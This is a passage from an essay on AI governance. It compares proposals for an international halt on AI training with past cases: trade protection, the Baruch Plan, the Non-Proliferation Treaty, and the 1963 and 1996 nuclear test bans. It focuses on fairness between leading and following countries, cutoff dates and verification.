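Protection seems to have helped some countries catch up in industries where there was a lot to learn. The general tariff in the United States, which Congress set in favor of whoever lobbied hardest, probably didn't help, so the country may have developed without much benefit from protection.

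### Hypocrisy, harm and intent

People who accuse a leader of "kicking away the ladder" are claiming that it used the means it now forbids, that the ban harms followers, and that it intends this harm. Each claim needs its own evidence, but people who establish one often talk as if they had established all three.

Hypocrisy is the easiest charge to support. The tariff table is enough to show it for Britain and the United States. The case is weaker for patents, because Chang's main examples are Switzerland and the Netherlands. The United States, which pushed hardest for TRIPS, has granted patents since 1790, though it refused copyright to foreign authors until 1891. But a leader's past is weak evidence about whether a rule is bad for followers. If Irwin is right, Americans who recommend free trade are recommending a better policy than the one their own country followed.

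To prove harm, a critic must show that the forbidden policy works and that the rule actually prevents countries from using it. The French and Korean studies support the first point for some industries. Irwin disputes the second, because Article XVIII of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main treaty on tariffs, lets governments of developing countries protect selected industries. Chang would answer that the same tariff ceiling does more damage to a country that is further behind. The United States had tariffs above 40% when its income per head was already three-quarters of Britain's. India's income per head was only about a fifteenth of America's when WTO rules led India to cut its average tariff from 71% to 32%.

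None of these studies measures what TRIPS did to poorer countries, and the Dutch example adds little evidence. By Chang's own figures, the Netherlands was the second-richest country in the world in 1820, but six others had passed it by 1913. It had no patent law for most of the period between 1869 and 1913. Chang blames the slow growth on Dutch laissez-faire in general. He may be right, but then the Dutch case is hardly evidence that doing without patents helps.

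Intent is the hardest to prove. Chang's best evidence comes from Richard Cobden, a leader of the campaign against the Corn Laws, who wrote that the factory system would probably never have taken hold in America and Germany if British tariffs had not made food expensive for British workers. Cobden evidently saw that free trade in grain could have kept Britain's rivals agricultural. But this was only one of his motives, and many other campaigners had reason enough in cheaper bread. Britain's bans on exporting spinning machines and on the emigration of skilled workers, which Juhász notes lasted until 1843, are a better example of deliberate obstruction, though they had nothing to do with free trade. They are hard to explain except as an attempt to keep the technology at home.

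A leader can also harm a follower while meaning well. In 1969 the World Bank helped block a Korean steel mill because it believed Korea "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel". This judgement was probably sincere, and perhaps correct about the Korea of 1969, but steel became one of the industries in the programme that Lane found so successful. Chang accepts that some people who recommend free trade sincerely believe it made their own countries rich. He thinks they may do more damage than cynics, because self-righteous people can be more stubborn than self-interested ones.

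### What carries over to an AI halt

The charge of hypocrisy applies easily to an early AI halt, and Chinese critics have already made versions of it against American proposals. If existing systems were grandfathered, the leader would keep those it built using the methods it now wants to forbid. But a developer may have to get close to a danger before recognising it, so whoever gives the first credible warning will probably have done what it asks others not to do.

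It is easier to show that a halt harms followers than that free trade does. Economists still argue about whether tariffs help a country catch up, but an AI developer clearly has to keep developing to catch up. Trade rules also left countries other ways to catch up. Japan, whose treaties with Western powers held its tariffs to 5% until 1911, set up state-owned model factories instead, and Korea used cheap loans. A universal halt would close every route if inspectors could enforce it. But it would also stop the leader, whereas Britain kept growing under free trade. A leader that proposes a halt purely to stay ahead must therefore value its lead more than everything its next systems could earn.

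Trade policy and AI development differ in who bears the risk. If Germany had put a high tariff on British yarn and List had been wrong about the benefits, Germans would have paid more for cloth and British exporters would have lost some sales. Most of the loss would have fallen on the country that chose the policy, which is a good reason to let it choose. Chang accordingly proposes giving poor countries more freedom. But if a follower trained an AI system that nobody could control, the damage could reach the leader and every country that had no part in the race. The leader would then have reason to want the follower stopped even if it did not care about keeping its lead. The follower has the same reason to worry about the leader's systems, including any that grandfathering would leave in use.

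Exemptions for followers therefore make sense only up to the level where the danger starts. Above that level, an exemption would defeat the purpose of the halt, however unfair the starting positions were. An individual halt already exempts the follower up to the trigger. If the trigger is set far below any real danger, the follower has much the same complaint as List and can fairly ask to go further.

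Nobody knows where that line is, so a follower may have to judge a warning that is sincere but mistaken, as the World Bank's seems to have been. Korea ignored the advice and built the mill. If the project had failed, Korea and its creditors would have borne most of the loss, whereas a follower that wrongly dismisses a warning about AI could harm everyone.

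## The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, a bigger lead than anyone now has in AI, and it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented the offer on 14 June. The Soviet Union, which was working on its own bomb, condemned the plan as a way to keep the American monopoly. In 1968 the two governments jointly sponsored the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which five countries may have nuclear weapons and every other member promises never to get them.

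### Control first or disarmament first

Baruch worked from a report that Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants had written for the State Department that March. They thought inspectors alone could never police nuclear energy, so an international authority would have to own the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could supply a weapons programme. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a safeguard in the proposal, which was to spread the authority's plants across many countries so that none would start far ahead if the agreement collapsed.

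The plan would have left countries fairly equal in the end, and the dispute was over how to get there. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) has the full speech. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its know-how, but only once a system of control was working and punishments for violators were in place. The change would come in stages, which Baruch left to the authority's charter. Meanwhile, other countries would have to let the authority survey their uranium and thorium.

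Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have disclosed military secrets at the first step, while the United States would have given up little until late in the process and could have walked away before then, losing almost nothing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Completing the plan would have ended the American lead, but if the process had stopped halfway, the United States would still have had its bombs and would also have known where the Soviet uranium was. Whether the offer was generous or a way to lock in the American lead depended on how likely the United States was to finish, which the Soviet Union could not check.

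Baruch had a safety reason for putting control first. He estimated that another country would need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but once the authority had plants in several countries, a government that seized one might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. International control would therefore have shortened the time other countries needed to catch up just as the United States disarmed. For the same reason, he insisted that no great power should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that the veto mattered much, since the only real sanction after a breakdown would have been the threat of war.

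Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. Governments would sign a ban on making, keeping or using atomic weapons, and within three months of its taking effect they would destroy all stocks, which only the United States had. According to a cable that the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) sent home that evening, Gromyko left policing and sanctions for a committee to work out. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The Americans would have disarmed with only Stalin's word that the Soviet programme had stopped.

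The Soviet position moved a little. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the delegation, warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether, and in November Stalin approved a call for permanent inspection bodies. In January 1952, more than two years after it acquired the bomb, the Soviet Union proposed that the ban and international control take effect at the same time, according to an American chronology from ICAAD.

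The commission approved Baruch's proposals at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. This was effectively a defeat, because the Soviet Union could veto the proposals in the Security Council. In his *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, Truman called the vote "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal". But most of the ten had no bomb programme to give up, so their votes are poor evidence of how the terms looked to a country that had one.

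### What the Americans wanted

American commitment to international control varied. Zaidi and Dafoe find every sign that the March report was a sincere proposal, but historians now think Baruch was only weakly committed to international control, if at all. He and his team regarded his plan as the most the United States could safely offer. They preferred no deal to a more generous one because they expected the country to stay dominant for decades without a deal. A harsher view, which Zaidi and Dafoe trace to the historian Shane Maddock, is that Baruch meant the plan as propaganda from the start. Truman was attracted to international control at first but lost interest by the middle of 1946, when he decided that concessions would not restrain Soviet foreign policy.

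"Dominant for decades" assumed that other countries would take that long to catch up, which was badly wrong. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually said the Soviet Union would need 20 years. He was counting partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he would not discuss, so his critics couldn't check his reasoning. Truman believed him. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime science policy, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Stimson, in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, gave a range of four to twenty years and argued that the exact number mattered much less than whether the Russians would be "willing and cooperative partners" by then. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. A leader that overestimates its lead will also overestimate what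 it can get by refusing to bargain, and Groves's estimate probably had that effect.

Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, gave the best contemporary account of how the offer looked from Moscow in *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence* (Wallace, 1946), a letter he sent the president that July, during the talks. He wrote that the United States was testing atomic bombs at Bikini, producing more of them, building long-range bombers, and seeking air bases across half the globe. He asked how Americans would feel if Russia had the bomb and they did not. He wanted a treaty that fixed "a definite sequence of events", which would have removed much of the American discretion over when to disarm. Truman asked for his resignation that September.

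A fairer sequence might still have failed. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from Stalin's files, the historian David Holloway points out that Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, told the UN General Assembly that the plan was a device for preserving the American monopoly. His accusation had some merit, but he would have had good reason to make it even if it had been false, because a follower that has already decided to catch up loses nothing by accusing the leader of bad faith.

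*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews what AI researchers have taken from this history. Boudreaux and colleagues, for example, conclude that rivals cannot be expected to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological advantage. I would put more weight on the order of the steps than on the final terms. The Baruch Plan would have ended the American advantage once it was fully carried out, but the Soviet Union had reason to object because it would have had to meet its obligations first, on the promise of a rival that was still building bombs.

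### The line at 1 January 1967

By the mid-1960s five countries had tested a nuclear bomb, and many more could have followed. In 1963 President Kennedy had warned that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The NPT, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in 1970, was meant to prevent that.

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published in full by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, defines a "nuclear-weapon State" in the third paragraph of Article IX as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other country counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since.

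| Country | First nuclear test | Position under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | August 1949 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| Britain | October 1952 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| France | February 1960 | Nuclear-weapon state, joined 1992 |
| China | October 1964 | Nuclear-weapon state, joined 1992 |
| India | May 1974 | Never joined |
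| Pakistan | May 1998 | Never joined |
| North Korea | October 2006 | Joined 1985, announced withdrawal 2003 |
| Israel | None acknowledged | Never joined |

The two groups have very different duties. Under Articles II and III, a non-nuclear state may not make or acquire nuclear weapons, and it must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitor all its nuclear material. A nuclear-weapon state promises in Article I not to give the weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear state build them. It may keep, improve and add to its own weapons, and it need not admit inspectors.

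The NPT grandfathered the existing nuclear powers much more generously than any of the AI halts discussed earlier would grandfather the leader. Even a universal halt at today's frontier, the rule most favourable to the leader, would stop the leader as well, whereas the NPT stopped only the followers. The world had a little under 40,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty opened for signature and about 70,000 by the mid-1980s, nearly all of them American or Soviet.

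In return, the non-nuclear states got two main promises. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. (Article V added cheap access to nuclear explosions for civil engineering, a use that seemed promising in 1968.) Article VI commits each party to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no date for a result, or even for the start of talks. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that the parties must also conclude disarmament negotiations, but set no deadline.

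A country that missed the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date can't later qualify as a nuclear-weapon state. An amendment needs a majority of all parties that includes every nuclear-weapon state, so any one of the five can block a change to the date. Other countries can become their equal only by staying outside the treaty, leaving it on three months' notice, or waiting for the five to disarm.

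### India's objection and China's

In 1965 India called for a treaty under which the nuclear powers would freeze production of nuclear weapons and delivery systems, ban all tests, make substantial cuts in their stocks, and promise not to use the weapons against countries that had none. The same treaty would commit non-nuclear countries to renounce the bomb. That year India also helped sponsor a General Assembly resolution calling for an "acceptable balance" of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear countries. After the superpowers' drafts left out nearly all of this, India's negotiator V. C. Trivedi said in 1967 that countries might tolerate an apartheid in nuclear weapons but not one in the peaceful use of atomic energy. He objected in particular to the ban on peaceful nuclear explosions, which exempted the five nuclear powers.

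India also objected to the treaty for security reasons. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested a nuclear bomb two years later. The treaty would have let China keep its bomb while India gave up the option of matching it. In 1967, Indian envoys sought a security guarantee from the existing nuclear powers but didn't get one that satisfied them.

India tested a nuclear device in 1974, which it called peaceful, and five more in May 1998. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister who soon became foreign minister, defended the 1998 tests in a *Foreign Affairs* article called "Against Nuclear Apartheid". Singh wrote that India had pressed for universal disarmament for decades and got nothing for its restraint. The NPT's members had made the treaty permanent in 1995, which in Singh's view legitimised the five arsenals indefinitely. India refused the 1996 test ban on similar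 grounds. Singh also asked why nuclear deterrence wouldn't keep the peace for India if it did so for Western countries. India would accept either disarmament or equal security for everyone, but not a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

The argument about consistency is hard to answer, because a government that calls its own bombs a source of stability has trouble explaining why its neighbour's are a menace. That doesn't mean the world is safer with more nuclear powers, since each new arsenal adds another chance of accident, theft or war. When India justified its tests by claiming equality with China, it gave Pakistan the same reason to test, and Pakistan did so within three weeks.

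China was hostile for different reasons. It wasn't yet in the UN, it was on bad terms with both superpowers, and in 1968 its press denounced the treaty as a fraud the superpowers had devised to preserve their nuclear monopoly. As late as 1984 Premier Zhao Ziyang called the treaty discriminatory, though he added that China did not favour the spread of nuclear weapons. China joined the treaty in March 1992. At the 2026 review conference its delegate called the NPT "the cornerstone" of non-proliferation and disarmament.

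China's decision to join is weak evidence that a suspicious follower can be persuaded to accept such a treaty. China had tested a weapon in 1964, 26 months before the treaty's cutoff for nuclear-weapon states, so it could join without giving up any warheads. Once it had joined, the treaty helped to keep Japan, South Korea and others from developing nuclear weapons. A country that had to give something up to join would be a fairer test.

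### Why most countries joined anyway

The IAEA's roll-call shows that four countries voted against the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the General Assembly in June 1968 and 21 abstained, including Argentina, Brazil, Spain, Algeria, India and France. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Is the Non-Proliferation Treaty Heading Toward Its Twilight Years* lists only India, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea and South Sudan as outside the treaty. Of the 25 states that withheld their support in 1968, all except India have since joined, and all of those except France joined as non-nuclear states.

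The treaty probably does more than protect the leaders, since so many other countries joined it. One explanation is that most countries fear a neighbour's bomb more than a distant superpower's. Argentina and Brazil both had sensitive nuclear programmes and complained of discrimination for years. They agreed to inspect each other in 1991, and Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Each gave up an option it might have wanted in return for confidence that its rival had done the same. The first campaign for such a treaty had come from Ireland, a small country with no nuclear ambitions, which began pressing the UN on the subject in 1958.

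Some states joined less freely. West Germany and Japan had American protection, which made the bomb less necessary, and South Korea ratified in 1975 under heavy American pressure. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) describes the arrangement as a kind of cartel, in which the superpowers worked together to keep others out. I don't think this contradicts the security explanation. A rule can serve the leaders and still leave most followers better off than no rule would, in which case the leaders have to coerce only the few who don't benefit.

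Those few often differed from the rest in where their main rival stood. Argentina and Brazil were on the same side of the line. India and China were on opposite sides, and Pakistan would not renounce the bomb while India kept the option. An AI halt that the leader proposed to its nearest competitor would put China in India's position, because the country China most worries about would have the better systems. Countries with no frontier developers are more like Argentina, and might well support a halt that China rejected. Their support would be little evidence that the terms were fair to China, just as the ten votes for Baruch's plan were little evidence that its terms were fair to the Soviet Union.

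### Did the treaty hold back the bomb?

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 as a non-nuclear state. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined soon afterwards and sent the Soviet weapons on their territory to Russia.

Governments with no interest in the bomb were the most likely to sign the treaty, so most members would have complied even if it had no effect. Simply counting compliant countries is therefore a poor test of whether it worked. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), tried to correct for this by accounting for how favourable each state already was to non-proliferation, and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. A statistical correction can't capture everything that makes a government sign,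 and alliances and the threat of sanctions also discouraged proliferation. But the result fits what happened in enough individual countries that I think the treaty had a real effect, though its size is uncertain.

The treaty failed with some members. Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes after joining. North Korea joined, built up its nuclear industry, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The United States and Israel have attacked nuclear facilities in Iran that were under IAEA safeguards, first in June 2025. The agency's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and American officials say Iran enriched uranium to levels with no civilian purpose. Iran and its supporters saw a country that the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons attack one that it forbids to have them. Whichever side broke it first, the bargain described in Article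 IV has not held with Iran.

### The promise in Article VI

The record on disarmament is better than Indian critics tend to acknowledge. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. Most of the reduction came from agreements between Washington and Moscow and from the end of the Cold War, so it's hard to say how much Article VI contributed. In 2000 the five nuclear-weapon states also gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, again without a date. But the reductions have stopped. Proposed wording for the 2026 conference, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, described progress as "stalled", with a new arms race under way.

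Kimball (2026) describes the position more bluntly in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without agreed limits for the first time since 1972. Russia had offered to respect the old limits for another year, but the United States had not accepted. None of the five was negotiating reductions with any other. Daryl Kimball runs an arms control advocacy group and writes as an advocate, but these facts aren't in dispute.

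The members review the treaty about every five years. They met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and failed to agree on a final document, for the third conference in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the main obstacle was a sentence about Iran, which the United States insisted on keeping and Iran refused to accept. The 2022 conference broke down over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant, and the 2015 one over a proposed meeting on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction. The unkept promise of disarmament didn't directly cause any of the three failures.

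The five nuclear states disagreed bitterly about Ukraine, Iran and one another's arsenals, but they still worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft text. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was lost, including references to the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to possess the weapons indefinitely. Singh had complained in 1998 that the five would treat the extension as such an entitlement. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said after the conference that the five were wrong to assume other states would keep their side of the bargain whatever the five did.

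China still bargains like a follower among the five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognizes. Its delegate Sun Xiaobo dismissed the American proposal for talks among all five as an attempt by the country with the largest arsenal to shift its responsibilities onto others. Kimball proposes that the five freeze their strategic launchers at current numbers. A Chinese planner in the middle of a build-up would see that as a universal halt while the United States has several times as many warheads. That view is accurate, and so is the American complaint that China is using the delay to build as fast as it can.

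### What an AI halt could do differently

The fixed date probably did more than anything else to make the treaty look like a closed club. The treaty recognised the countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967, though the weapons became no more dangerous on that date. A country that tested just after it would have had the same bomb but none of the rights. A capability trigger can avoid this problem if it applies to every system above the threshold, regardless of when the system was built. Exempting existing systems would bring back the cutoff date and give every developer a reason to finish its next system before the agreement took effect.

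The NPT also offered other states no route to equal status except disarmament by the five, which they couldn't control. An individual halt lets a follower catch up as far as the trigger. A universal halt doesn't, and a follower would reasonably ask what would end it and who could block that decision. If resuming required the leader's consent, the follower would be in much the same position as a non-nuclear state trying to change the cut-off date in Article IX.

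Like the Baruch Plan, the treaty raised the problem of which side had to act first. The non-nuclear states accepted a duty that inspectors could check immediately, in exchange for one that the leaders could postpone. As a crude remedy, the 1968 text had a majority of members decide after 25 years whether to extend the treaty permanently or for a further fixed period or periods. A series of short renewals would have let members ask every few years what the five nuclear-weapon states had done about Article VI. In 1995 they made the treaty permanent instead, and since then a member's only way to withhold its side of the bargain has been to leave.

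## Bans on nuclear testing in 1963 and 1996

A ban on nuclear tests is the closest nuclear parallel to a halt on AI training. Governments test nuclear devices mainly to find out whether new designs work. If they stop testing, they can keep their existing warheads and build more of the same designs, but they struggle to develop better ones. A halt on training that grandfathered existing AI systems would similarly let developers keep those systems while making it hard to develop better ones.

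A halt on AI training would bind a follower more tightly than a nuclear test ban does. A country can build a crude bomb without testing it, as the United States did with the design it dropped on Hiroshima, though tests matter more for hydrogen bombs and for warheads small enough to fit on a missile. An AI developer can't build a system without training it. A training halt would also be harder to police, because a nuclear explosion shakes the ground, while a training run looks from outside much like any other work in a data centre.

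### The 1963 treaty and underground tests

The campaign against nuclear testing began in response to fallout. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll accidentally contaminated Marshall Islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A month later India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, became the first statesman to call for a "stand still" agreement on testing, according to the United Nations' *Ending Nuclear Testing*.

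The three nuclear powers of the time first tried an informal pause. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop testing from 31 October, and the United States then carried out 37 tests in the seven weeks before the pause. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 116 tests worldwide in 1958, twice as many as the year before, and none in 1959. The Soviet Union broke the pause in September 1961 and carried out 59 tests by the end of that year, which it could hardly have done without preparing during the pause. In 1962 the world total reached 178.

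The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows underground tests as long as no radioactive debris leaves the testing country. The preamble states the goal of ending all testing but gives no date, and any amendment needs the consent of all three original parties.

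The superpowers knew how to test underground, so they moved their programmes there. The United States ran 347 tests up to the end of 1963 and 683 after that, while the Soviet Union ran 221 before and 494 after. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, as most campaigners had wanted, but it hardly slowed the arms race.

China, which had not yet tested a bomb, denounced the treaty on 31 July 1963, before the three governments had signed it, as "a big fraud to fool the people of the world". According to extracts in Taiwan Today, a magazine hostile to Beijing, China objected that the treaty separated an end to testing from the abolition of the weapons. The three nuclear powers could therefore legally go on making, stockpiling and using them. In a text published in Peking Review (1963), China proposed instead that every country give up nuclear weapons completely. Like Gromyko's plan of 1946, this would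 have required the United States to give up an arsenal, while the country proposing it had only a weapons programme to give up.

NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge* reported that August that a State Department spokesman had dismissed as propaganda the charge that Washington was conspiring with Moscow to keep China from getting the bomb. The denial was misleading. In July Kennedy had told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would help to limit or prevent China's nuclear development, or accept American action to do so. Khrushchev didn't take up the idea. China was right about one American motive, although Washington was also worried about fallout.

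China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) pointed out that the United States had carried out several dozen underground tests since the treaty, and said of the nuclear powers, "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty." The leaders had written the ban to suit themselves, and it did little to stop China, which never joined the treaty, tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and went on testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

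### The last tests before the 1996 ban

The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. Talks on banning all nuclear explosions began in Geneva in January 1994. In 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty made it permanent on the understanding that the talks would finish by 1996, which gave countries that still wanted to test a deadline.

| Country | Tests to the end of 1963 | Tests from 1964 to September 1996 | Total | Last test before the ban |
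|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 347 | 683 | 1,030 | September 1992 |
| Soviet Union | 221 | 494 | 715 | October 1990 |
| France | 9 | 201 | 210 | January 1996 |
| Britain | 23 | 22 | 45 | November 1991 |
| China | 0 | 45 | 45 | July 1996 |
| India | 0 | 1 | 1 | May 1974 |

These figures are sums of the Arms Control Association's yearly counts. The American total rises to 1,054 if it includes 24 joint tests with Britain.

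France had not tested since 1991, but in June 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced a final series in the South Pacific. France carried out six tests by the following January, despite protests across the region. Chirac said the results would let French scientists rely on simulation afterwards. China tested six times during the talks. It had tested eight times in the 1980s and 11 times between 1990 and July 1996, roughly doubling its yearly rate. Hall (2026) recalls in *30 years later* that the announcements of further tests strained the talks.

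China conducted its last nuclear test on 29 July 1996 and began a moratorium the next day. In the accompanying statement, summarised in Our China Story's *Chinese government suspended nuclear testing*, China said that more than 30 years of effort had given it an effective nuclear force for self-defence. On 24 September it became the second country, after the United States, to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

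In 1963 a test ban would have kept China from getting the bomb, and by 1996 China had the weapons it considered essential. That explains much of why it opposed the first ban and accepted the second. But in 1996 China agreed to stop testing permanently after 45 tests, when the United States had run 1,030 and had much more advanced warheads. This concession is better evidence that a follower can accept a halt than China's decision to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which didn't require it to give up any weapons or tests.

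*Holding the line* (2026), an opinion piece in the state newspaper China Daily, presents China's testing moratorium as restraint in response to the demands of non-nuclear states. It also says that China tested least of the five recognised nuclear powers, though Britain conducted the same number of tests.

### What the leader could still do

In August 1995 President Clinton committed the United States to a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. In return, the weapons laboratories got Stockpile Stewardship, a programme to maintain the arsenal without tests, with a planned budget of about $4.5 billion a year. Its scientists use supercomputers to calculate how a warhead implodes and burns. They check the calculations against records of past explosions and gather new data from "subcritical" experiments, in which ordinary explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.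 The National Ignition Facility in California adds data on fusion by firing 192 laser beams at a tiny target.

All the nuclear powers may do this kind of work, but the United States entered the ban with the most test records and the best computers. It has since extended the life of its older warheads and fitted one bomb, the B61, with a guided tail, so that it can destroy the same target with a smaller explosion. The United Nations nevertheless holds that the ban makes it almost impossible to develop new or more advanced weapons. Both can be true if "new" means a new design for the nuclear explosive, since simulation is most reliable for designs close to those already tested. The leader kept improving its weapons, though more slowly and mostly in parts other than the explosive.

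American specialists have said openly that the ban protects their country's lead. After President Trump called for new tests in October 2025, experts interviewed for Defense News warned that other countries would follow and could then catch up with the United States in nuclear knowledge (Losey 2025, *Experts*).

### India's refusal and the rule on entry into force

India was the first country to call for a nuclear test ban, but it refused to sign the 1996 treaty. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, objected that the text set no timetable for disarmament and banned only explosions, which would let the nuclear powers keep refining their weapons in laboratories. She also said the treaty wasn't in India's security interest. The complaint about laboratories was accurate, but India still had the security worries that had helped keep it out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

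The rules on entry into force made the dispute worse. The treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries, all of which had nuclear reactors or research programmes in 1996, have ratified it. Britain, Russia and China insisted on a list that included India, Pakistan and Israel, because they didn't want to bind themselves while those three stayed free to test. India took this as an attempt to force it to join, and in August 1996 it blocked the treaty in Geneva, where decisions required consensus. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to three, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Only Bhutan and Libya voted with India.

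India and Pakistan both announced moratoriums after their tests of May 1998. Indian officials said India's tests had provided data for computer simulation, much as Chirac had said of the French series. India had also prepared a test in December 1995, before the ban was ready, but called it off after American satellites spotted the preparations and the United States applied pressure.

The 1996 treaty cannot take effect until 44 listed countries ratify it. This rule was meant to keep holdouts from staying outside the ban, but it lets any one of the 44 block the treaty. Nine have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification: the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran, Egypt and North Korea. The 1963 treaty needed ratification only by the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, and it took effect 66 days after they signed it. Governments planning an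 AI halt would face the same choice. They could start quickly without the countries that are behind in AI, which would then be free to continue, or wait for everyone and perhaps never start.

### Evidence against the charge

For most of its history, a complete test ban was something weaker countries demanded of stronger ones. In January 1991, non-nuclear members of the 1963 treaty used its amendment clause to call a conference on extending the ban to underground tests. The United States and Britain opposed the idea, and either could veto it. The American opposition suggests that Washington did not see a complete ban at the time as a way to preserve its lead.

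Even in 1999, the US Senate apparently didn't see the 1996 test ban as an advantage for the United States. That October it rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48; approval required a two-thirds majority. Republican opponents argued that the ban would make it harder to modernise the American arsenal and that adversaries would cheat undetected, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Supporters replied that the ban would preserve the American advantage, so the two sides disagreed about whether their own country would gain from it.

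Party politics also played a part, so the vote doesn't prove that the treaty was a bad deal for the United States. But a single hidden American motive is implausible, because the treaty's American supporters included both people who wanted to keep the lead and people who wanted to end the arms race, while many of those who cared most about American superiority voted against it. A follower can learn about the leader's intentions by looking at who opposes the proposal at home. Still, the rejection did little harm to the United States, which kept the option of testing while most other countries held back.

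### The ban in 2026

The 1996 treaty is still not in force, despite 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, but countries have largely obeyed it. There have been ten tests since 1996, compared with an average of 55 a year between 1955 and 1989, and North Korea is the only country to have tested this century. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Trump said in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, but his energy secretary said that the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosion, and by late September 2026 there had been none.

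The current dispute is about tests too small to detect reliably. Early in 2026 the United States accused China of a very low-yield explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. China denies testing, and Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said in October that the seismic data were inconclusive. On-site inspections might settle the matter, but they can't begin until the 1996 treaty takes effect.

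Both governments have looked for ways round the problem. On 30 September the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off conventional explosives under the Nevada desert to improve detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). A week later, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported that Washington was pressing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites and discussing them with China. In November Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation, was still warning that one test could set off a "domino effect", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026).

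### The start date and scope of an AI halt

Announcing a halt in advance encourages a rush to finish work before it starts, as happened with nuclear tests in 1958 and 1995. The rush would probably be worse with AI, because a training run that finishes the day before a halt yields a working system that its owner can use for as long as the halt lasts, while a last nuclear test yields data for a weapon that engineers may still have to build. The side with more chips would gain most from the months before the halt.

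Negotiators could prevent a rush to start training runs before the deadline by backdating the halt to the day they announced the talks. But that would also deny the follower a final series of runs, and China might well not have signed in 1996 without its final series of nuclear tests. It may be worth letting a follower complete a fixed number of training runs, below a level that both sides consider safe, in exchange for its signature. The leader would lose some of its advantage, and the follower would have less reason to start everything it could before the deadline.

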